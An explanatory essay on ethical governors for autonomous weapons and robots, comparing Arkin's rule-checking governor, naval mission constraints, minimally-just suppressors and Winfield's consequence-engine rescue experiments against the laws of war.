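# Rule Checking and Outcome Simulation in Ethical Governors for Lethal Autonomous Systems

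## What is an ethical governor, and what must one for weapons decide?

An ethical governor is a software component that reviews a robot's proposed action and can permit, block or change it before the robot carries it out. It sits between the controller, the program that works out what the robot should do next, and the actuators, which are the motors, switches and weapon releases that carry out the controller's commands. If a command to fire fails the review, the weapon does not fire, and the controller or a human operator has to find another plan. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the original version for weapons and took the name from James Watt's governor for the steam engine, which kept the machine running within safe limits.

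Arkin and colleagues later adapted the governor for a small humanoid robot that steps in when relations between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver go wrong. But a governor matters most on a weapon that no person supervises shot by shot, because it is the last check before the weapon fires. In UNODA (2017), a set of papers on such weapons from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, Arkin defines lethal autonomy as a machine's ability to attack a selected target without a human starting or confirming the attack. A commander still gives the machine its mission, and the machine has no free will; people have delegated a decision to something they programmed.

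Arkin argues for building an ethical governor because armed robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure what it is looking at. People under stress also tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin considers a likely factor in the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But Arkin also cautions that ethical codes are abstract, their conditions are open to interpretation, the actions they call for are often vague, and two rules can conflict in the same situation. In 2017 Arkin described the whole field as being at a very early stage of basic research, with battlefield use probably a decade or two away.

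A governor also depends on the robot's perception system, which labels each person or object and gives the label a probability, called the classification confidence. If that system labels an ambulance as a troop carrier with 99% confidence, the governor can reason correctly from that label and still approve an attack on the ambulance.

### Two ways to review an attack

Suppose a drone has found an enemy convoy on a road near a hospital, and its controller proposes to fire a missile.

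A rule-checking governor compares the proposal with a list of constraints. A constraint is a machine-readable prohibition or obligation, together with the conditions under which it applies. Some constraints come from the laws of war, and others come from the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when and how its members may use force in a given mission. For the convoy, the governor would check whether the perception system has identified the trucks as military with enough confidence, whether the trucks are inside the area where the drone may attack, and whether the missile's blast would reach the hospital. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the shot. In Arkin's design, the shot also requires an obligation to attack that derives from a human commander.

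An outcome-simulating governor starts from a list of things the drone could do. It could fire now, fire from another direction, follow the convoy until it has left the hospital behind, or fly on. The governor runs each option through an internal model, a simulation of the robot itself, the other agents and the surroundings, and then compares the predicted results. In its textbook form the comparison is a sum. If p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, and h(o) is the harm that the designer has assigned to that outcome, then the expected harm of the action is

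H(a) = Σ p(o | a) × h(o)

and the governor prefers the action with the lowest total. Say that firing now has a 20% chance of killing ten patients and otherwise harms no civilian. Its expected harm is two deaths. Waiting ten minutes might cut the chance to 1%, and the expected harm to a tenth of a death, but the convoy might get away. Whether an escape counts as harm, and how much, depends on the values the designer put into h.

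The best-known work on this design comes from Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England. He calls the simulator and evaluator a "consequence engine" and has tested it on small laboratory robots, but never on weapons.

Philosophers call the two kinds of reasoning deontic and consequentialist. Deontic reasoning works from duties to determine whether an act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, while consequentialist reasoning judges an act by its results. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield reports asking the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who concluded that the robot does implement consequentialist ethics, but only in a limited sense. She reasoned that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so the robot can take account of one kind of moral consideration. It does not follow that the robot can choose the right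 action all things considered.

Winfield added that a practical advantage of judging actions by their consequences is that a machine can estimate them, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot with deontic ethics. That seems too strong as a general claim, since Arkin's group had already built a prototype that checked prohibitions for a simulated drone. A computer can easily check a prohibition, but it is hard to establish the facts that the prohibition mentions, such as whether a man beside a truck is a civilian. A simulator also needs those facts to predict how many civilians an attack would harm.

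The labels "rule checking" and "outcome simulation" describe only how each design makes its final decision. Arkin's governor checks whether an action breaks a rule, and Winfield's robot compares the predicted outcomes of its possible actions. But Winfield's robot also has rules for minimising harm, which he describes as hard-coded, and Arkin's governor also estimates collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects from an attack on a military target.

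### What the law requires

A governor for weapons has to follow existing law. The main rules on attacks are in a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross as *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977). According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025, while the United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. Much of its content also binds states that have not ratified it, as customary law, which arises from states' general practice. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) found that state practice has made the proportionality rule customary both in wars between states and in other armed conflicts.

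Distinction is the basic rule. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct operations "only against military objectives". Article 51 bars attacks on civilians and protects them "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A farmer who picks up a rifle therefore loses protection while fighting and regains it afterwards. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Because the same truck can meet this test one day and not the next, a fixed list of targets cannot replace the test.

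The treaty also requires an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian or a combatant to treat that person as a civilian (Article 50). If an attacker doubts whether the enemy is using a normally civilian place, such as a house, school or place of worship, for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not (Article 52). Neither article sets a numerical threshold for doubt, but a program that acts on classification confidence needs one, so an engineer has to choose it. Choosing between 90% and 99.9% is a legal judgement, even if it looks like a technical setting.

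Article 41 protects anyone hors de combat, meaning out of the fight. A person qualifies by being in the enemy's power, by clearly expressing an intention to surrender, or by being unconscious or otherwise too wounded or sick to defend themselves. The protection lasts only while the person abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. It covers people whom an attacker recognises as hors de combat and those who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as such. An attacker who fails to notice raised hands is therefore not automatically excused, and if a governor's cameras cannot detect a surrender, better reasoning will not solve the legal problem.

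Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Sari's *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* describes this as an absolute ceiling on expected incidental civilian harm, although, according to Diakonia's *The principle of proportionality*, civilian harm and military advantage have little relevance to each other.

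Article 57 then lists precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and they must warn civilians in advance where circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

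For a governor, these rules translate into different kinds of computation.

| Rule | What a governor must establish | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51, 52) | Whether the target is a combatant, a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, or a military objective | Mostly present fact |
| Presumption in doubt (Articles 50, 52) | Whether doubt about the target remains | Present fact |
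| Hors de combat (Article 41) | Whether the person is captive, surrendering or incapacitated, and neither fighting nor escaping | Present fact |
| Proportionality (Articles 51, 57) | How much civilian harm to expect, and for what military advantage | Forecast |
| Precautions (Article 57) | Whether more checking is feasible, and which weapon, moment and target would endanger civilians least | Present fact and forecast |

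The division is not perfectly clean, because whether destroying a bridge "offers a definite military advantage" belongs to distinction but is partly a question about the future. The rules still separate well in the convoy case. The trucks are a lawful target if they are military, and the drone may never aim at the hospital. Harm to patients from a missile aimed at the trucks goes into the proportionality assessment, and the duty of precaution may require the drone to wait. A designer could instead encode "never fire if the blast reaches a hospital", which is simpler than these rules and probably stricter.

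### A prohibition that good results do not lift

In a variant of the example, the convoy is carrying rockets towards a town, where they will kill fifty people, and the only way to stop it is to fire on a family's car with four people inside so that the wreck blocks the road. A governor that only adds up deaths would approve the shot. Under the treaty, the shot is a direct attack on civilians and therefore unlawful, however reliable the forecast. Nothing in Article 57's list of precautions can authorise such an attack.

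The laws of war do not accept the defense that a war crime saved more lives than it took. Blum (2010) objects to this in *The Laws of War and the "Lesser Evil"*, writing that in many cases "the laws of war demand an excessive sacrifice of lives". At Agincourt in 1415, Henry V ordered the killing of severely wounded French soldiers as an act of mercy, which would be a crime today. The atomic bombings of 1945 would also be crimes today, even if one accepts the claim that they shortened the war.

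Blum considers three explanations. The first is deontological and holds that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. The second is rule-consequentialist. It holds that a strict rule has better results if everyone keeps to it, because soldiers are uncertain what their acts will lead to, one exception leads to another, and the effects may spread to other conduct. The third concerns how institutions make, judge and enforce the law. Blum finds none of these a convincing reason to exclude the plea altogether, and proposes a defence for people who break a rule to reduce harm to people other than their own compatriots, who could reasonably expect to succeed, and who had no less harmful way of doing it.

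A later reply, *The Pseudo Kindness of Wartime Lawbreakers*, accepts that the law is meant to reduce the net harm of war but argues that this utilitarian aim does not require utilitarian means. An unqualified legal rule fixes in advance what counts as compliance, so there is no natural place for calculating the lesser evil case by case.

The disagreement matters less for the design of a governor than one might expect, because both sides agree on what the law now is. Blum's proposal would also leave the primary rules unchanged, since it only offers a justification to a defendant who has broken one. A governor meant to keep a weapon within the rules would therefore have to refuse the shot at the car under either view. The rule-consequentialist argument about uncertainty also applies with some force to machines. If soldiers are poor at predicting whether killing four people will save fifty,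 a simulator with no data from the town is unlikely to be more accurate.

Proportionality and precautions, by contrast, require prediction. Judging whether the expected harm is excessive means estimating that harm, and choosing the least harmful weapon means comparing what each would do. A governor that contained only prohibitions on targets would approve a strike on a truck that was a lawful target, even in a crowded market. The law therefore combines prohibitions on targets, which rule checking handles more naturally, with norms about effects, which outcome simulation handles more naturally. It also puts the prohibitions first. In its casebook, the ICRC sets out the limits on who and what an attacker may target before it discusses the effects of an attack on a lawful target.

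### Three tests and two kinds of error

A comparison of the designs has to cover at least three things. The first is distinction, meaning whether a governor stops attacks on people and objects that the law protects. The second is proportionality, meaning whether it can predict civilian harm and judge when that harm is too great, together with the precautions that reduce harm. The third is what happens in situations the designers did not foresee. The treaty's duties still apply when something unexpected appears, but a rule checker may have no constraint that fits it, and a simulator may have nothing in its internal model that behaves like it.

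A governor can make two kinds of error on each test. It gives a false permission when it approves an action it should have blocked, such as a strike on a convoy that turns out to be ambulances. It makes a false refusal when it blocks a permissible action, for instance when it mistakes a water tower for a minaret and lets an enemy column drive past. Raising the confidence threshold usually reduces false permissions but increases false refusals. The legal presumption in favour of civilian status gives designers a reason to accept more false refusals, and nothing in the articles on distinction, proportionality and precautions obliges a force to attack. False refusals can still do harm, because the column that drives past may go on to kill soldiers or civilians, and commanders may switch off a governor that keeps blocking lawful attacks.

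A single accuracy figure does not distinguish false permissions, where the governor approves an unlawful attack, from false refusals, where it blocks a lawful one. If 50 of 1,000 proposed attacks are unlawful, a governor that approves everything is right 95% of the time but stops none of the 50. One that blocks everything makes no false permissions but 950 false refusals. Any useful evaluation has to report separately the share of unlawful proposals that the governor permits and the share of lawful proposals that it refuses.

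The proportionality rule concerns the harm an attacker could expect, which may differ from the harm that follows, so these errors can't be counted from outcomes alone. If a strike kills a child whom no feasible check would have found, approving it was not necessarily a false permission. Approving a reckless strike is a false permission even if the strike happens to hit nobody.

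## How does a rule-checking governor decide whether to fire?

The US Army Research Office funded the best-known rule-checking governor, which Arkin built with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to that office, describes the goal as an artificial "conscience" that limits a robot's actions according to the laws of war, the rules of engagement and other requirements.

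Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the governor was one of four parts. Ethical behaviour control builds limits into each of the robot's behaviours, so that fewer unlawful proposals arise. If an attack causes worse damage than predicted, an ethical adaptor makes the robot less likely to release the weapon in similar circumstances. If this happens enough times, the robot stops attacking altogether. A responsibility advisor tells operators who is responsible for the mission.

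Formally, the governor is a simple function. If ρ is the response that the controller proposes, and P is the set of lethal responses that the rules allow, then

G(ρ) = ρ if ρ is in P, and the null response otherwise

where the null response does nothing lethal. The hard part is working out whether ρ belongs in P.

### What a constraint contains

The governor stores each rule as a small record. The table shows the fields, with the prototype's rule on cultural landmarks as the example.

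| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Marks the rule as a prohibition or an obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Names the source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Switches the rule on or off for a mission | Active |
| Brief description | Gives operators a label | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Gives operators the legal text | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science |
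| Classification | Lets the governor apply rules in groups | Discrimination, proportionality or military necessity, for instance |
| Logical form | States the condition that the program tests | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The two descriptions are included so that an operator can find out why the governor allowed or blocked a shot, and they do not affect the decision.

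In this example, the legal text bans attacks on cultural property, while the logical form bans attacks on any identified target close to such property. The logical form is therefore stricter, and the drone may not attack a tank parked beside a museum even if a small missile would leave the museum undamaged. The logical form also does not specify how many metres count as "proximity". Another part of the program has to define that distance, so whoever writes that part decides a legal question.

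The governor keeps its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which rarely change and which nobody can edit without a two-key procedure. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Long-term memory is designed to contain only prohibitions, which matches the treaty's rules on attacks, since those contain no duty to attack. Obligations to fire come from the mission's rules, so a drone that took off with an empty short-term memory could not fire.

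Arkin's group did not try to encode all of the law. Arkin told Weng that this is impossible for now, and that designers should pick the laws that matter in one narrow situation, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper. Arkin would also limit such systems to high-intensity wars between states and keep them out of counter-insurgency, where their behaviour would be harder to predict.

### From sensor data to a decision

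A review begins when the controller proposes to use a weapon. A component called the evidence generator converts the proposal, the perception system's labels, the geography of the mission and any outside intelligence into logical assertions, such as "target is within the kill zone". It posts these on a blackboard, a shared store that the rest of the governor can read. The governor recomputes the assertions for every new proposal, so a truck that has left the kill zone no longer counts as inside it.

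Next, the constraint marshaller fetches all the active constraints from both memories and passes them to the constraint interpreter, a logic program based on the language Lisp. The interpreter matches the assertions on the blackboard to the terms in each logical form. The governor then follows this order:

```
while the robot has authority to use lethal force,
      military necessity exists,
      and a person has assumed responsibility:

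    if the target is not sufficiently discriminated:
        do not fire

    else if any active prohibition is true:
        do not fire
        if the target has surrendered or is wounded:
            treat it as a non-combatant
            tell friendly forces to take a prisoner
        else:
            report the prohibition and replan

    else if no active obligation is true:
        do not fire
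        continue the mission

    else:
        search for a weapon and release position
            with acceptable collateral damage
        if the search succeeds: fire
        otherwise: do not fire
```

"Sufficiently discriminated" means that the classification confidence is above the threshold for the mission. The whole test fits on one line. Let D stand for a discriminated target, F₁ to Fₘ for the prohibitions, O₁ to Oₙ for the obligations and C for acceptable collateral damage. While the conditions at the top of the loop hold, the drone fires only if

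D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ C

is true. A single true prohibition stops the shot, however many obligations favour it. A single true obligation is enough to satisfy the third term.

The tests depend on one another. The landmark constraint applies only when the drone has discriminated the target, so it would not by itself stop a shot at an unidentified shape beside a cathedral. The first test stops that shot. An engineer who reused the constraint in another program without the first test would leave a gap in the protection of cultural property.

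This governor allows the drone to fire only if an obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it. In ordinary reasoning about duties, by contrast, people may do whatever no rule forbids. Suppose the drone correctly identifies an enemy lorry in open desert, inside the kill zone and far from any civilian. No prohibition applies, but the drone still holds its fire unless an obligation applies, such as the prototype's rule that it must engage enemy convoys. If a commander forgets to load an obligation, the drone therefore holds its fire. Forgetting a prohibition is far more dangerous, because every other check may still pass and the drone may fire when it should not.

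Using obligations in this way also removes a choice that soldiers have. A soldier who may lawfully shoot can still decide not to, out of pity or because something feels wrong, but the drone fires once the other checks pass. Whoever wrote the convoy rule made that choice before take-off for every convoy the drone might meet.

The interpreter sends its result to the lethality permitter, the gateway between the controller and the actuators. If the result is a suppression message, the permitter replaces the attack with a non-lethal action. In the prototype, the drone continued its mission. The governor also sends the planner a list of the constraints the proposal failed, so that the planner or a human commander can look for an alternative.

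### The funeral in the cemetery

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, Georgia Tech's software for specifying and simulating robot missions. A simulated fixed-wing drone flew a set path with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. It had authority to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. The researchers gave it a crude controller that proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

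In one scenario the drone finds a muster of enemy soldiers attending a funeral, and the controller proposes to attack them. The evidence generator posts assertions that include:

- the target is within the kill zone
- the target is discriminated
- the target is a muster
- the target is in proximity of a cultural landmark

The interpreter then tests the active prohibitions, each of which is true if the attack would violate it. The ban on attacks outside the mission boundaries is false because the soldiers are inside the kill zone. The ban on attacking hospitals is also false because the only hospital on the map is in the other zone. The landmark prohibition is true because the drone has discriminated the target and the program classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The interpreter therefore sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, which blocks the attack. The planner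 receives a notice of the suppression and the constraint responsible. The governor stops before checking whether the drone is obligated to attack musters.

Legally, this may well have been a false refusal. Enemy soldiers do not become civilians by going to a funeral, and the constraint's full text mentions buildings and historic monuments but no graves. The governor refused because somebody had decided that a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. A commander could still have good reasons for wanting that rule.

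The scenario shows that the governor's parts work together and that it can report its reason for blocking a shot. It provides little evidence of how the governor would perform on real sensor data. Arkin's group assumed that accurate target discrimination was achievable, and Dennis and Fisher (2018) note in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the case studies supply the necessary information in advance. The drone did not have to work out from a blurred image that the men were soldiers or that the stones were graves. The demonstration did not include rates of false permissions or false refusals, or a comparison with human pilots facing the same scenes.

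Arkin told Weng that the prototype was a proof of concept that his group never meant for the field, and that the project ended around 2010. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that it was unclear when, or whether, the US Defense Department intended to use the system.

### Attaching the rules to the mission

Brutzman, Davis and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School thought that a governor could be much simpler. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), they argue that ethical constraints belong inside ordinary mission plans, just as a ship's crew follows its rules of engagement throughout a voyage. They wanted mission orders that an officer could read, test and take legal responsibility for.

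Their software for unmanned submarines copies the chain of command on a crewed one. The lowest level moves the rudders and diving planes. The middle level, which corresponds to the officer of the deck, runs behaviours such as searching an area and maintains a model of the vehicle's surroundings. The top level, which corresponds to the captain, works only with whole tasks and whether each one succeeded or failed, and does no arithmetic.

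A mission is a flow chart of such tasks, each with one next step for success and another for failure. In the group's standard example, the vehicle searches area A and takes a water sample there if the search succeeds. It then searches area B, meets a second vehicle in area C and goes to a recovery position.

Constraints are yes-or-no conditions attached to tasks, and they must hold before and during the work. The vehicle might have to confirm that it is outside a hazardous area or within an allowed time window. A human supervisor, a simulator or the vehicle's own sensors can supply the answer, but every condition must have an answer. If the answer is no, the task counts as failed, and the vehicle takes the step the chart prescribes for failure. In one test, a person stood in for the sensors and answered that the vehicle could not search area A ethically. The program dropped the task and moved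 on to area B, then aborted the mission after a second no.

This simplicity makes thorough testing possible. A chart without loops has a limited number of routes, and the standard example has only 18 possible sequences of success and failure, so an officer can walk through all of them before launch. Arkin's governor is harder to review by hand because even 20 independent assertions have more than a million combinations of true and false. A program could check them all, but there are too many for an officer to read. For both designs, such testing does not show whether the sensors will give the right answers at sea.

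Brutzman and colleagues criticise Arkin's project for depending on strong artificial intelligence, undeveloped models of moral reasoning and a robotic version of guilt. This is reasonable as a criticism of the ethical adaptor but less fair as a criticism of the governor, which checks true-or-false statements against a list of rules, much as the critics' own constraints do.

The naval design leaves out most of the law. It has no procedure for judging proportionality and could not easily have one, because no sensor gives a yes-or-no reading of whether expected harm is excessive. When the vehicle detects a legal difficulty, such as the group's example of an enemy submarine escaping into a prohibited marine preserve, it either aborts and returns to base or refers the decision to its commanders. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* points out that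 long distances and long missions limit an operator's control, so referral may not always be possible. The vehicle would then have to abort, which is usually acceptable if it is taking water samples but less so if it is protecting a convoy.

The setting also makes the problem easier. Charts show most seabed infrastructure, trawlers are easy to locate, and few civilians move about underwater. Most of the constraints the group later wrote for its standard mission concerned safe navigation. For example, the vehicle had to stay 1,000 metres from shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep, and be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres. By then the group had also given each task a separate exit for constraint violations, so that the mission plan could treat a legal problem differently from a mechanical fault. Brutzman, in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, lists later scenarios that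 involve people, such as finding a sailor overboard and escorting lifeboats, which will test the approach harder than an empty seabed does.

### Blocking only the clearest cases

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose encoding even less law. They call Arkin's governor "maximally-just" because it is meant to determine everything that is permissible, including under proportionality and the rules of engagement. They think this is prone to error, especially when interests conflict. Their "minimally-just" alternative leaves the choice of target to people and puts a simple suppressor in the weapon. The suppressor calls off a strike if it detects a protected site, a sign of surrender, or a protected symbol such as a red cross.

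The strongest reason for this design is that it starts from weapons armies already use. An ordinary guided missile flies to its coordinates regardless of what is there. If engineers add a suppressor and change nothing else, the missile can only hit the same targets or fewer, so the suppressor cannot create a new unlawful strike by itself. Arkin's governor lacks this guarantee because it comes with a robot that proposes its own attacks.

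A minimally-just weapon reverses Arkin's default by carrying out its order unless it recognises a reason to stop. It therefore does not protect anyone it fails to recognise, such as a farmer in a field who wears no emblem. Galliott and Scholz mention a guided bomb that struck a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing. A suppressor would have prevented that only if its makers had designed it to recognise passenger trains. The weapon also does not assess how many civilian deaths a target is worth. The targeting team must still make nearly all judgements of distinction and proportionality.

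An enemy could exploit the suppressor by painting red crosses on its ammunition trucks. The treaty prohibits this as perfidy, but some armies would do it. Galliott and Scholz reply that the Red Cross could help to expose false markings, and that the weapon reacts only to protected objects that the targeting team did not expect. A team that already knew about the false crosses could therefore still attack. The reply works less well for a cross that appears after launch. It also seems to mean that the weapon will still attack a real hospital if the team has wrongly cleared it as a target.

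| | Arkin's governor | Naval mission constraints | Minimally-just weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the proposed action | The robot's controller | Mission orders written by people | A human targeting team |
| Conditions for going ahead | Discriminated target, no prohibition, an obligation and acceptable collateral damage | A yes to every constraint on the task | No unexpected protected symbol, site or surrender |
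| Result with no rules loaded | The drone never fires | The vehicle carries out every task | The weapon strikes as ordered |
| Proportionality | Computed on board | Left to people | Left to people |

Encoding more law lets a machine act with less supervision, but engineers must then make more legal judgements in advance. The two smaller designs leave many of those judgements to people who may be far away or in a hurry.

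### Is the idea philosophically sound?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias thinks the whole approach is mistaken, and in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) he calls the comparison with a steam-engine governor dangerously misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants it to run at a safe speed, and the governor helps achieve that. An army wants to win, and a governor that protects enemy civilians will sometimes get in the way. Matthias also objects that treating morality as correcting deviations from a known right action leaves out conscience and dissent, and that the design confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules.

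The last criticism is largely right, but it is a limited objection to the design. Arkin's governor checks whether an attack complies with selected laws and orders, so "legal governor" would be a more accurate name. A machine that reliably did this would still be useful, even if it weren't called ethical.

Matthias gave a more concrete example in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, a German interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012). Arkin's book quotes rules of engagement from the Kosovo conflict. One protects civilians and civilian objects, while another, as Matthias reads it, makes any aircraft flying in enemy airspace a legitimate target, including airliners. He concludes that contradictory rules cannot guide a machine. But Arkin's governor resolves this particular conflict by testing prohibitions first. The rule protecting civilians is a prohibition, so the governor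 will not fire on an airliner as long as the perception system recognises it. Contradictions of this type make the governor refuse to fire, which is the less dangerous outcome.

The conflict of interest is harder to answer. Matthias points out that military officials write the rules of engagement in secret, and that an impartial morality would occasionally favour the enemy. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin himself cites a survey that supports this worry. In the 2006 survey, by the US Army Surgeon General's office, just under 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq said that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. Whoever loads a drone's short-term memory would face the same pressure, and the design lets operators override constraints. Galliott and Scholz propose open access to the code and data of their suppressor, which is a partial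 remedy, but open access is easier for a program that recognises red crosses than for one that contains a force's current orders.

Arkin's main defence is that robots should be judged against human soldiers, who often behave badly. In the same survey, about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. Arkin expects robots to do better partly because designers can leave out anger and fear, and because robots could combine information from more sensors than a person can follow. Robots might also report violations by the soldiers around them.

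These figures show room for improvement, but not that a governor would provide it. Much of the reported misconduct involved kicking people or breaking things, while the governor reviews only lethal attacks. A fair comparison would also need the robot's error rate in similar conditions, which the cemetery scenario did not measure. Arkin says it is too early to tell whether the work will succeed.

The defence also does not answer the point about dissent. Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that people can refuse immoral orders, as some Germans did under the Nazis and some soldiers did during the Arab Spring. The governor can refuse an order too, and in Arkin's online survey for the Army, 59% of respondents said that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, although the typical respondent was a young Western man who liked technology. But the governor can refuse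 only under rules that somebody has loaded, and a regime planning a massacre would not load the rule against it. Such robots might commit fewer crimes out of rage or panic but offer no resistance to crimes that their commanders had planned.

When Reisener and Lehr asked Matthias about robots with public code, independent designers and an agreed morality, he conceded that such a machine might act better than a person in war. He objected that none of those conditions holds in the real world.

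## How does an outcome-simulating governor choose an action?

In a Robohub post from November 2013, Winfield, who built the consequence engine, recalls writing two years earlier that robots cannot be ethical. He thanks his collaborator Michael Fisher for arguing with him until he took the question seriously. By 2014 his group had a working robot, which Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe in *Towards an Ethical Robot*.

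### The loop

The robot was an e-puck, a small wheeled machine. Its consequence engine repeats the same steps every half second:

1. A tracking system supplies the current position and heading of the robot and of the other agents.
2. The engine lists the actions that the robot could take next.
3. For each action, the engine simulates the next ten seconds, using models of the robot, the other agents and the surroundings.
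4. An evaluator gives each predicted outcome one danger score for the robot and another for each of the other agents.
5. A set of rules called the safety/ethical logic compares the scores, and the engine passes the weighted actions to the controller, which makes the final selection.

The simulated robot has an exact copy of the real robot's controller, according to *Experiments in artificial culture*, a later account of the design. It can therefore react to an obstacle in the same way as the real robot.

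The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in half a second. That was enough to simulate about 30 actions for ten seconds each. Winfield's group generated the 30 actions by laying a six-by-five grid of points over a one-metre square and treating a move to each point as one action. Ten seconds was a short horizon, because the other robots could cover only about 70 cm in that time.

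This budget allowed one simulation per action, so the engine predicted a single outcome for each and had no equivalent of the probabilities in the textbook formula for expected harm. Running ten simulations per action to see how often each one goes wrong would have cut the list to three actions. Faster computers have since made this limit much less important.

In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), Winfield explains that the consequence engine runs alongside the robot's controller and blocks actions with bad consequences. He stresses that it does not control the robot. Depending on the designer's purpose, "bad" could mean unsafe, unethical, or "not allowed" under an industrial standard.

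### A person walking towards a hole

Winfield and his co-authors explain the scoring with an example in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot has four possible actions. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a probable fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls |
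| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls |

The safety/ethical logic then applies one rule:

```
if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does:
    allow the actions that are safe for the robot
otherwise:
    allow only the actions that are least dangerous for the person
```

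The person's scores differ, so the second branch applies and only "ahead right" remains. The robot bumps into the person to keep her out of the hole. If every action left her at 10, the first branch would apply and the robot would protect itself, which is sensible because it cannot help her. The rule gives the person absolute priority whenever the robot can make any difference to her score, even if reducing it from 4 to 3 would destroy the robot.

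Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the e-puck's program calculated a weighted sum for each action instead of applying this if-then rule directly. The sum combined how close the action took the robot to its goal, whether it endangered the robot or a "human", and how close it brought the robot to the humans. The program picked the action with the highest total. The researchers set the weights so that the sum behaved like the rule, with danger to a human overriding everything else. An outsider can check the if-then version by reading it, but would need calculation or testing to check the weighted one.

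### The rescue experiments

The researchers ran the trials in a 220 by 180 cm arena. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software, and a second e-puck played the person. This proxy human could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole. The researchers had programmed the hole into the world model, so the ethical robot did not have to discover it. A laptop ran the simulation and sent the results over Wi-Fi.

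When the ethical robot was alone in the arena, it always steered around the hole to its goal. When one other robot, acting as a proxy human, headed for the hole, the ethical robot left its route and drove into the proxy human's path. In every run, the proxy human's own obstacle avoidance then turned it away from the hole, and the ethical robot went on to its goal.

The engine predicted that the proxy human would continue in a straight line at the same speed, which was only roughly true. The errors had little effect because the engine restarted from updated positions every half second, and the errors shrank as the two robots got closer.

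The third trial had two proxy humans, at equal distances from the hole and heading for it at the same time. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) gives the results of 33 runs:

| Proxy humans saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

The robot had enough time to save one of the two proxy humans but often failed. Videos of the runs showed that it started towards one, switched to the other when the engine detected the second danger, and then had too little time left to save either. The engine kept no record of its previous choice, so it could reverse that choice in each half-second cycle.

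The successes came from small chance differences. The robots never started at exactly the same place and moment, and the engine sometimes detected one danger a cycle before the other. The 58% rate of runs with at least one rescue therefore reflects how uneven the starts happened to be and would be a poor estimate of how well the design handles dilemmas in general.

The group deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two proxy humans because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should settle it. In their workshop slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) also reject the obvious remedy of remembering the first decision and sticking to it, calling it "just as bad". That seems too harsh for this arena, because a robot that picked one proxy human at random and kept going would probably have saved at least one in most runs, without judging which of them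 mattered more. Sticking to a first choice is more dangerous when the situation can change afterwards, for example if the person the robot chose stops safely by themselves.

### The Ethical Layer

Winfield's next version ran on NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, call this version an Ethical Layer because it sits on top of an existing robot controller.

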